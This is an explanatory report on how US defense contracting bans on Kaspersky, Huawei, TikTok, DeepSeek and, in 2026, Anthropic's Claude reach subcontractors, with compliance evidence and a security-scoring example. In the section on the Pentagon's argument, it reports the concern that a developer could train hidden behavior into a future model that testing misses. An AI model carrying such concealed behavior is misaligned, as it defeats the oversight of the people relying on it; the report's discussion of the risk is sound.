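Some supplier duties do not concern security. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that in October the Pentagon's principal director for contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance on AI purchases in support of President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The June GSA draft included a similar requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles." These policies cover the answers government users get from AI the government buys, and do not limit which tools a contractor's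 employees may use in their own work.

### The fiscal 2027 act

Congress does not appear to have finished the next authorization act. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a version passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the defense spending bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still cites the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. No new provision binds contractors until the president signs a final text. The final act could widen section 1532 or give section 1513 the deadline it lacks. Contractors might get little warning, since the DeepSeek ban took effect within 30 days of enactment.

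## How far down did earlier bans on named products reach?

Before banning DeepSeek, Congress banned other companies' technology from federal contracts in much the same way. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 covered Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Section 889 of the next year's act covered telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, along with some security equipment from three other Chinese firms, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. A 2023 spending act covered TikTok, the video app from the Chinese company ByteDance.

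Each ban first had its own clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The rewrite of the FAR merged those clauses into one, FAR 52.240-91, which Pentagon contracting officers have used since February 2026. A Department of Homeland Security summary lists the clauses that the new one replaced.

| Clause | What it forbids | Flow-down | Employees' own devices | Checking and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
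| Kaspersky (2018) | Supplying it to the government, or using it to develop contract data or deliverables | All subcontracts | Not mentioned | No standard for checking; report within 3 business days |
| Section 889, part A (2019) | Supplying systems that depend on Huawei or other listed equipment | All subcontracts | Not mentioned | A statement when bidding; report within 1 business day |
| Section 889, part B (2020) | Any use of such systems by the contractor, on any work | None | Not mentioned | A statement after a "reasonable inquiry"; report within 1 business day |
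| TikTok (2023) | Having or using the app on technology used under the contract | All subcontracts | Covered if used on the contract | None |
| Merged clause (2026) | Supplying any of these products or using them in contract work; part B continues | All subcontracts, except for part B | Mentioned only for TikTok | "Reasonable inquiry" for every ban; report within 72 hours |

### Products sold and products used

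The Kaspersky clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Hardware, Software, and Services* (2023) let a contractor run Kaspersky's antivirus program on its payroll computers but not on the workstation where an engineer wrote a test report for the government. It also covered other companies' products, such as an email filter, if they had a component using software that Kaspersky had developed even in part. Contractors had to report Kaspersky products only if they had provided them to the government, so a company that found the program on the engineer's workstation had broken the rule, but the clause did not require it to tell anyone.

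Section 889 has two parts. Part A stops agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that use the listed equipment as "a substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Part B stops agencies from contracting with a company that *uses* such systems, even if it uses them only for work unrelated to the government. Under part B, a prime contractor with a Huawei router in an office that handles only airline work needs a waiver to win a federal contract. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08* (2020) justifies the rule by arguing that a theft of data from a contractor's own systems could also harm the government.

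The clause banning TikTok applies to information technology that a contractor uses or provides under the contract. Under the statutory definition, a contractor's equipment counts only if the contract requires its use, or requires its use to a significant extent in doing the work. Equipment acquired "incidental to" a contract does not count. A machine shop could therefore plausibly argue that the ban does not cover its office laptops.

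### The ban that stayed with the prime

Part B of Section 889, the ban on contractors' own use, does not flow down to subcontractors. It is in paragraph (b)(2) of the old clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), and paragraph (e) requires contractors to put the substance of the clause in all subcontracts, "excluding paragraph (b)(2)." The merged clause, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 40* (2026), makes the same exception under a new paragraph number.

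The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the FAR, believed that under the statute it could not extend the ban to subcontractors at any tier. Congress had barred agencies from "entering into" a contract with an entity that uses the equipment, and according to the Federal Register notice, an agency enters into a contract only with the prime contractor. A law-firm article on JD Supra gives the same interpretation of the rule.

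Suppose the machine shop in the drone example runs its office network on a Huawei router. Under the old clause, the shop could keep the router because it is not part of the actuator housings the shop supplies. The drone drawing could pass through the router every day without anyone breaking the rule, even though part B was meant to prevent data theft. If the prime owned the same router, the agency would need a waiver before awarding the prime a contract.

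Part B could still affect a supplier indirectly, because it bans a prime from using any service that uses the listed equipment. If the prime exchanged drawings with the actuator maker through a file-sharing site that the actuator maker ran on Huawei switches, the prime would be using such a service. Under the 2020 notice, companies were therefore expected to examine suppliers whose equipment they use. The rule does not cover the machine shop's router, because the prime never uses the shop's network.

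The FAR Council also considered extending part B to a contractor's US parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, but neither the old clause nor the merged one does so. The government interpreted the 2020 rule as barring contractors from using an internet provider whose backhaul, the links between local networks and the main one, ran on listed equipment. The merged clause allows contractors to use such providers.

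For subcontractors, however, the merged clause appears to be stricter. The old clause passed down only a ban on providing the equipment to the government. The merged clause also passes down a ban on using it "in the performance of the contract," which would cover the machine shop's router whenever it carries the drone drawing. A subcontractor could reply that the paragraph containing this ban cites only part A, which is about what agencies buy, and that the drafters were consolidating old rules rather than adding one.

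Contractors often pass these clauses on by number. Yulista's *TEAS Contract Commercial Products & Services Flowdowns* (2025), a defense contractor's list for its suppliers, includes the Kaspersky and section 889 clauses in a long list, each with a title and a date. A supplier that looked up the section 889 clause would find a ban on its own use of the equipment, and would have to read on to paragraph (e) to learn that this ban did not apply to it. Some suppliers may have removed equipment they were entitled to keep.

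The FAR Council's reading also matters for DeepSeek. King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), a law firm's client alert, states that section 1532 also applies to subcontractors. That is hard to reconcile with how the FAR Council read similar wording in section 889.

### Employees' phones

Because TikTok is mostly a phone app, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's TikTok clause had to deal with phones that employees own, and it covers "equipment provided by the Contractor's employees." The notice announcing the clause, *Federal Acquisition Circular 2023–04* (Federal Register, 2023), explains that a personal phone is exempt if the employee does not use it to perform the contract. An engineer who reads project email on a personal phone cannot have TikTok on it, but a colleague who leaves their phone in a locker can.

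The government expected compliance to be easy and required no supply-chain review or reports. It assumed that contractors already had tools to block websites and remove apps, and would only need to update their policies and explain the rule to staff. That may be realistic for a large prime that manages its employees' devices, but a 40-person shop is unlikely to manage anyone's personal phone and would have to rely on asking people to delete the app.

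The Kaspersky and section 889 clauses do not mention employees' devices, so it is unclear whether an employer is "using" Huawei equipment when an engineer reads work email on a personal Huawei phone. In the merged clause, only the TikTok paragraph mentions employees' equipment, which suggests that the other bans do not cover it. But a phone that an employee uses on contract work could arguably be covered, since the ban on use in performing the contract makes no exception for employee-owned devices. The TikTok ban is the closest model for an AI ban, because a machinist can open a chatbot on a personal phone as easily as a video app.

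### What a "reasonable inquiry" requires

Part B required every bidder to state, after a "reasonable inquiry," whether it used the listed equipment. The section 889 clause defines that inquiry as a search for information "in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the equipment, and it does not require an internal or outside audit. The 2020 notice explained that the information would mainly be documents and other records.

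A prime can therefore search its purchase records for the word "Huawei," find nothing and truthfully state that its inquiry revealed no use. It does not have to inspect its buildings or network cabinets, or ask its suppliers what they own. A records search would miss a router that a landlord installed or a camera sold under another brand. The standard also favors companies with poor records, since a firm that has never listed its equipment holds less information to search.

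There were reasons to keep the standard this light. According to the 2020 notice, an average of about 103,000 companies a year won federal contracts in fiscal years 2016 to 2019, and 73 percent of them were small businesses. The government estimated that each bidder would need 20 hours just to become familiar with the new statement. Requiring an audit as well would have driven some small firms out of federal work. Buying telecommunications hardware also tends to leave records, so a search of invoices will find much of it.

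The merged clause extends the reasonable inquiry standard to Kaspersky and TikTok, which previously had none. A records search works less well for these products. TikTok and free chatbots cost nothing to install, so an invoice search will not find them.

Under the merged rules, submitting an offer now counts as a bidder's representation that it has made the section 889 inquiry and found no listed equipment. A bidder that cannot make that representation must file a disclosure. The Kaspersky and TikTok bans have no matching representation, so the government learns of violations of them only if a contractor reports them or someone else finds them.

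### What happened when someone looked

Nobody appears to have published a count of the reports contractors have filed under these clauses, the waivers agencies have granted, or the contracts agencies have ended because of a banned product. The best evidence is a 2023 audit by the GSA Office of Inspector General, *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items*. It examined a GSA program that lets agencies order from nearly 64 million products and services at prices negotiated in advance. Agencies bought about $7 billion of telecommunications items through the program between October 2018 and February 2022.

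GSA relied mainly on sellers' own certifications and on a keyword search of its shopping website, which it ran nine times in that period. The search flagged 2,787 items on 131 contracts. Specialists confirmed that 32 of the items, on 23 contracts, were banned products. In all 23 cases, the seller had certified that it did not provide or use banned products.

The figure of 23 out of 23 shows that certification did not stop these sellers, and that GSA learned nothing from their certifications. It doesn't mean that most certifications were false, because the search started from sellers with banned items, and nearly all sellers would have certified that they had none.

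The auditors also checked the price lists of 34 contracts and found banned items on four of them, or 12 percent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 27 percent, even if the auditors chose the contracts at random. In two of the four cases, GSA had already found the item in its search and hidden it on the website, but the seller had left it on the price list, from which agencies could still order.

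The consequences for sellers were mild. One reseller put a banned item back on the website several times between August 2020 and September 2021. GSA assessed 26 contractors it considered repeat offenders, mainly to educate them about the rules. Seventeen of them had listed only accessories for banned products, which the rules allow. GSA's guidance suggested sending a letter of concern for each offense and not renewing the contract after the fourth. GSA had no process for telling agencies that they had bought a banned product. It agreed with all the auditors' recommendations, including refunds to those agencies and tougher action against repeat offenders.

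Three years later, sellers were still unsure how GSA checks compliance. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Multiple Award Schedule Key Areas Impacting Compliance* (2026), a trade association's June list of requests, includes a question about how GSA evaluates section 889 compliance.

The audit covered companies that sell directly to the government and list their products on a public website, where violations should be easiest to find. It did not look at subcontractors or at part B. No website lists the routers in contractors' offices, so a keyword search cannot find violations of a ban on using them.

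At the Pentagon, contracting officers applying a separate defense ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment may rely on a bidder's statement unless they have an independent reason to question it, according to the July 2026 Department of War memo. A contractor that later discovers a banned product reports it through a Pentagon website. The Defense Cyber Crime Center notifies the contracting officer, who consults the office that needs the product about what to do next. None of these steps produces a public record, so outsiders may not see every report.

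Companies also had good reason not to ask for a waiver. An agency head could grant one from part B only until August 2022. The bidder had to supply a compelling justification, a full account of the listed equipment in its supply chain and a plan to remove it. The agency then had to consult the intelligence community and notify Congress. The FAR Council expected this to take at least a few weeks and allowed agencies to choose a bidder that didn't need a waiver. A company could therefore lose the contract by disclosing listed equipment, while a narrow search that found nothing cost it very little. A false statement could lead to termination or False Claims Act liability only if someone discovered it.

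There may be little published enforcement because contractors removed nearly all of the banned products, or because few people looked for them. The GSA audit gives some support to the second explanation, since both the agency and the auditors found violations when they searched. Listed equipment was also common in at least one industry, as the 2020 notice cites a Rural Wireless Association estimate that part B would affect at least a quarter of its carriers. This evidence isn't enough to tell how many subcontractors have broken the rules or to assume that most have.

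### Why control weakens with depth

The government's records contain little about subcontractors, and an agency cannot check what subcontractors use if it does not know who they are. In its 2023 TikTok notice, the government counted 116,133 companies that had won federal contracts in fiscal 2022, including 76,206 small businesses, but it had no data on how many subcontracts went to small businesses.

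A prime usually knows its first-tier suppliers because it pays them. It may not know who supplies those companies, and the merged clause gives it no right to find out or to inspect lower-tier companies. A prime can negotiate for both rights with its direct suppliers, but they have a commercial reason to keep their sources secret, since the prime might buy directly from those sources next time.

The prime therefore has to rely on its suppliers' answers. If the drone prime asks the actuator maker whether anyone working on the drone uses a banned product, the actuator maker can search its own records and ask the machine shop. The shop may ask its IT provider, or it may answer "no" because it has no record of what equipment the provider uses. So the prime could get a wrong answer even if everyone in the chain is honest.

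The number of clauses makes careful replies less likely. Contractors had to pass four FAR clauses down to commercial subcontracts in 1995 and 27 in January 2025, according to a paper by the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025). Merging the product bans reduces the count somewhat, but the merged clause is long and also covers drones, sanctions and government-wide orders excluding particular suppliers. Each subcontractor must obey those orders, but the flow-down omits the duty to check the government's database for new ones every three months, so subcontractors depend on the company above them to pass on new orders.

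Section 836 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to set up a public repository by January 1, 2027, where companies can register and attest that their products meet sourcing rules. King & Spalding expects the repository to give the Pentagon a better view of lower-tier suppliers, and expects more requests for the names and owners of companies at several tiers. That would help with the first problem, finding out who the suppliers are. But registration is voluntary, companies provide the information themselves, and the repository covers the products they sell, so it would not record which software a machine shop uses in its office.

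In a simple model, each company passes a clause on to its suppliers with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. The share of companies that the clause reaches at tier *n* is then *p* to the power *n*, so that share can shrink quickly down the supply chain.

| Chance that each company passes the clause on | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
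| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

In the drone example, the actuator maker is at tier 1, the machine shop at tier 2 and the IT provider at tier 3. If each company passes the clause on 80 percent of the time, the clause reaches the IT provider in about half of such chains. These figures are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured *p* for any of these clauses.

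The model is unrealistic because companies don't behave independently of one another, and this can push the result in both directions. Some primes manage their suppliers strictly and choose suppliers that do the same, so failures cluster in the careless chains. Suppose that every company passes the clause on in nine chains out of ten, and nobody does in the tenth. Ninety percent of first-tier companies still pass it on, but the clause reaches 90 percent of tier-three companies instead of 73 percent. A shop may also receive the clause from a second defense customer if the first forgets it.

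Other effects lower the real figure. Companies further down are usually smaller and do less defense work, so they are probably less likely to pass clauses on. If the chance of passing a clause on were 95 percent for the prime, 85 percent for the first tier and 70 percent for the second, the clause would reach 57 percent of tier-three companies. Applying the primes' rate to every tier would give 86 percent. A single mistake can also affect many companies, for example if a large buyer leaves a clause out of the standard terms it sends to all its suppliers.

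A company that receives a clause may not comply with it. If the clause reaches 73 percent of tier-three companies and 80 percent of those comply, it works at 58 percent of tier-three companies. Checking compliance is harder still, because suppliers have to pass the prime's question down the chain and the answers back up. If each of the three links passes on the question 90 percent of the time and returns an accurate answer 90 percent of the time, the prime gets a reliable answer about a tier-three company 53 percent of the time.

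## What happened when the Pentagon told contractors to stop using Claude?

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a social media post that the Pentagon was banning Claude, the language model made by the American company Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and defense contractors had built it into products they sold to the government. Officials wrote the legal justification over the next few days, and two courts have since disagreed about it. The bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok had gone in roughly the opposite order, beginning as acts of Congress and then reaching contractors as numbered clauses.

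### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In June 2025 the government authorized Claude at FedRAMP High, which is stricter than the FedRAMP Moderate baseline that the 7012 clause sets for CUI. The data rules therefore gave contractors no reason to avoid the authorized version.

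In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon held that suppliers should not add their own limits on military operations to those set by law.

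On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Amodei three days to accept it. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop dealing with the company.

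| Date in 2026 | Event | What it meant for a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth's announcement | No business with Anthropic of any kind, if taken literally |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs letters under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | No Claude in the Pentagon work that either law covers |
| March 5 or 6 (accounts differ) | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days | A ban to come in "all current and future contracts" |
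| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California over section 3252 and in the D.C. Circuit over section 4713 | No change |
| March 26 | The California court suspends the announcement and the section 3252 designation | Section 4713 still applies |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation | No change |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic on section 3252 | Section 4713 still applies |
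| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, 2-1 | No Claude in the Pentagon work it covers |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | No change while the request is pending |

### What section 3252 covers

Congress created the section 3252 power in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left Pentagon systems open to attack. The DFARS limits the power to "covered systems," which are information systems that an agency or its contractor runs for intelligence, cryptologic work or command and control of forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The term also includes classified systems and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. Routine business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management do not count as mission-critical.

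Officials may also exclude a supplier of information technology bought to go into a covered system if tampering with that technology could endanger the system. For a contractor's own technology, the DFARS uses the same test as the TikTok ban, and that test does not cover equipment acquired "incidental to a contract."

If the drone from the earlier example carries weapons, its flight-control computer is a covered system, and the prime may not build Claude into the software that runs on it. The prime's accountants may still use Claude for payroll, and the machine shop may use it to write quotes.

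Government lawyers told the California court that the designation excluded Anthropic "as a contractor or a subcontractor" from procurements involving national security systems. But contractors don't have to include DFARS 252.239-7018, the clause that goes with the statute, in their subcontracts, so below the first tier the exclusion depends on what each company writes into its purchase orders.

The statute also requires the Secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain to Congress which ones the Pentagon considered. Hegseth signed the determination, but Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the record. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

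### "Any commercial activity"

Hegseth's post went much further than section 3252. He declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have forced the machine shop to cancel a Claude subscription it used only for quotes. A cloud company that offered Claude to hospitals would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

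The government conceded in court that this part of the announcement had no basis in statute. According to Lawfare, a Justice Department lawyer told Lin at a hearing that it was no longer in the case. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and government lawyers had earlier refused to agree to an order blocking it. Lin treated it as a binding decision, partly because the Pentagon can choose its contractors and could quietly stop hiring any that kept doing business with Anthropic. Three days after the post, the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) had already written in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that the order appeared to exceed section 3252 but "could be enforced informally."

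### The second statute and its flow-down

Hegseth's other letter relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 4713 covers almost any information technology, including cloud services and products with other technology embedded in them. It also covers the processing of information on systems subject to the CUI program, whether or not the government owns them. The machine shop's server, which holds the controlled drawing, probably falls under section 4713 but not section 3252.

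According to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, both letters apply to all of Anthropic's affiliates, but neither applies to a contractor's commercial work. An engineer at the prime contractor could therefore use Claude on an airline job but not on the drone work.

Mayer Brown advised that the 2018 act binds contractors through FAR 52.204-30, a clause that also applies to all subcontractors. The merged product-ban clause now covers the same kind of order. Under the older clause, if a contractor's quarterly check finds a new order that could affect its supply chain, the contractor must make a reasonable inquiry and, within three business days, report any banned product it supplied or used on the contract. It must report its plan for fixing the problem within ten business days.

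Whether Hegseth's letter triggered these duties is debatable. The clause enforces exclusion and removal orders, which the Secretary issues under a different section of the 2018 act, while section 4713 governs an agency's own purchases. Mayer Brown treated the clause as applying anyway, even to unmodified contracts. If that reading is wrong, a subcontractor had no duty to drop Claude until its customer passed on an instruction to do so.

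The chief information officer's memo would have supplied such instructions. It extended the prohibition to all contracts with defense companies and called for adding the restriction to those contracts. Even this version of the ban would have reached subcontractors only if each company passed it on to its own suppliers.

### Claude inside other companies' products

Anthropic often has no contract with the organization that uses its model. It supplies Claude to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and since March 2025 national security users have accessed the government version through partner companies' platforms. Commercial software firms also connect their products to Claude over the internet. A contractor may therefore use Claude but pay a cloud company or software vendor instead of Anthropic.

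Neither statute makes an exception for these routes. Section 4713 covers embedded technology, and the FAR clause applies to anything that a banned source "produced or provided," so Claude still counts as Anthropic's product when another company sells it. The ban does not cover the seller's other services. A prime contractor that runs Claude on a commercial cloud would have to stop using the model but could keep its storage and email there.

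Work already done with Claude is a harder case. Suppose an engineer at the actuator maker used Claude in January to help write the motor-control firmware. The firmware contains no Anthropic product, and it does not change when Anthropic releases a new model. But the FAR clause also covers using a banned product while performing a contract, so the company might have to report the use even though it could keep the firmware. Trade associations complained to the California court that their members had no clear guidance on this.

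Claude would also have been hard to find when it was built into other software. A search of the actuator maker's invoices for "Anthropic" might count as a reasonable inquiry, but it could find nothing even if the company's design software sends every question to Claude.

### What contractors did

The best public record of contractors' conduct covers the four weeks between Hegseth's post and the March 26 injunction. The government did not dispute that defense contractors using software connected to Claude began assessing their reliance on Claude, or that many sought to end that reliance. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. An Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trump's order to civilian agencies, which include the FDA, explains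 that switch better than any Pentagon rule.

Some agencies targeted Anthropic's role in other companies' contracts. An internal State Department message called for canceling everything with Anthropic and for staff to "strip them out as a sub." The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

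The trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members having to reengineer what they sold to the government. The other accounts came from Anthropic employees. Both the associations and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the harm was large, but the government did not contest the main facts, which makes the accounts more credible. Still, most of the evidence is about inquiries and plans, and it does not establish how many defense contractors removed Claude, or whether any machine shop did.

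There is even less evidence that anyone checked whether contractors had stopped using Claude. Lin's account of their response includes no signed certificates, no answers from suppliers about their own use and no inspections. The 180 days in the chief information officer's memo ran out at the start of September, and nobody appears to have published a count of what contractors had removed by then.

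Contractors also received conflicting instructions, and a company following the news would have had to change its policy at least three times in six weeks. According to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the government said in a court filing after the March injunction that it had removed the labels and cleared contractors to keep using Claude. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in place. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, then reported that the designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

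Small suppliers could read the announcement on the same day as the largest prime contractors, whereas a flow-down clause reaches them only if their buyers copy it into contracts. But the announcement described a ban on all business with Anthropic, and suppliers had to learn from someone else that the law covered much less. Companies with no duty to drop Claude still had a reason to, because the Pentagon could decline to renew a contract without explanation.

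### What their lawyers advised

Law firms filled some of the gap in official guidance. On March 2, before any formal letter existed, Mortlock and colleagues told contractors to review where they used Anthropic's technology in products for the government and to prepare alternatives. In a March 10 update, Mayer Brown recommended that contractors inventory their use of Claude on government work and record any cost or delay from switching, since those records might support a claim for more money. The firm also warned that continuing to use Claude under a contract containing DFARS 252.239-7018 might count as a failure to mitigate supply chain risk, even if no customer had told the contractor to stop.

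After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome went further and suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That goes well beyond the Pentagon work that section 4713 covers, but it may make business sense for a firm that earns most of its money from defense and cannot easily keep two sets of AI tools separate. None of this advice shows that clients followed it, although Lin cited law firms' alerts as evidence that the industry took Hegseth's announcement seriously.

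### The Pentagon's argument

In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael made the Pentagon's case. He argued that a language model is a black box, that its maker could disable it or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon could not rely on a company that wanted to restrict lawful uses. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. In a later declaration, Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to request any exception to their limits.

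The government later conceded that real-time access was not its "true concern." It argued instead that Anthropic could build its own moral and policy judgments into the next version of the model during training, without telling the Pentagon. Such hidden behavior can be hard to detect by testing. Two of the three appeals judges raised similar concerns at the May 19 hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas called the model unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

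In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) makes a version of the argument that does not depend on sabotage. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning around a tool does need to know in advance that it will do the job.

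The Pentagon's strongest supply-chain argument was that Section 4713 is more useful if the Secretary can exclude a product across the board, because the Pentagon does not know how each of its contractors uses it. The appeals court accepted this argument. The majority wrote that the Secretary chose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every prime contractor's use of Claude.

### Anthropic's argument

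Anthropic replied that the law did not cover its dealings with other customers and that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking out. It pointed out that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude without a designation, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The designation mainly affected companies that wanted to keep using Claude in their own work.

The evidence on the technical claims favored Anthropic. Neither side disputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its usage limits by technical means. The government offered no answer to Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. A new version reaches military users only after the Pentagon and cloud companies have tested it, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. The worry about hidden behavior in a future version is reasonable, but it applies to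 every AI developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

Lin found it hard to reconcile the government's conduct with a real fear of sabotage. Government customers had praised Claude during the two years that Anthropic's limits had been in place. On March 4, a day after the date on Hegseth's letters, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government was later discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company for cybersecurity work.

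Most of the evidence of retaliation came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term without public comment. This argument has some merit, because Hegseth had required the term for all AI contracts in January and Anthropic did refuse it. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but not why it would order a contractor such as a machine shop to cancel its subscription.

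### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin's August 27 ruling concerned section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She concluded that the law targets covert acts and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it due process. Her final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

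The D.C. Circuit ruled on section 4713, which has a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's detailed account of the opinion, explains that the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Katsas and Rao held that no bad motive is necessary, and that it was enough that Anthropic decides through training what each new version of Claude will do. They wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

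The two courts did conflict on retaliation. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic could respond afterward and Hegseth had, on June 3, rejected its request for reconsideration.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" in the same sentence as sabotage and malicious functions, she read it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that whichever firm replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes the ruling as a source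 of uncertainty for any commercial supplier. That seems right, at least for AI companies, many of which forbid some uses of their models. Under the majority's reading, such a restriction could be the basis for a designation if the developer can enforce it.

### The position in December

In its October 13 petition, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The full court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed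 pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

As of early December, the section 4713 designation apparently still stands and the section 3252 designation does not. A prime may not use Claude on Pentagon work that section 4713 covers, whether it buys the model from Anthropic or through a cloud company, but it may use Claude for its other customers. A subcontractor should check its purchase orders, because a customer may have written in a wider ban than the law requires and not removed it after the California ruling.

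## How accurate were contractors' own security scores?

Almost nobody recorded whether contractors stopped using Claude in 2026, but compliance with the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules is better documented. For new contracts since November 30, 2020, the Pentagon has required companies that hold CUI to have a NIST SP 800-171 score in its database, the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). Government assessors later checked some companies, so there is evidence of how far a contractor's assessment of its own security can differ from an outsider's.

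### From 110 down to -203

A company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses points for each requirement it has not met. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, it loses five points if the gap could let someone exploit the network or steal CUI, three if the damage would be confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect.

| Deduction if unmet | Number of requirements | Example | Largest total deduction |
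|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 42 | Limiting system access to authorized users | 210 |
| 3 points | 14 | Encrypting CUI on mobile devices | 42 |
| 5 points, or 3 if partly in place | 2 | Multifactor authentication; validated encryption | 10 |
| 1 point | 51 | Preventing the reuse of user names | 51 |
| No score at all | 1 | A written system security plan | None |

The deductions add up to 313, so a company that has a security plan but meets nothing else scores -203.

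Suppose the machine shop that holds the drone drawing meets 105 of the requirements and falls short on five.

| Requirement | What the shop has | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | A code for administrators and remote log-ins, but only a password for staff at their desks | 3 |
| Validated encryption | Encryption software that has not passed the government's FIPS 140 tests | 3 |
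| Vulnerability scanning | None | 5 |
| Analysis of system logs | The server records log-ins, but nobody reads the records | 5 |
| Testing the incident response plan | A written plan that the shop has never tried out | 1 |

The shop loses 17 points and scores 93. It also needs a plan of action explaining how and when it will close these gaps. Without one, it loses another three points and scores 90.

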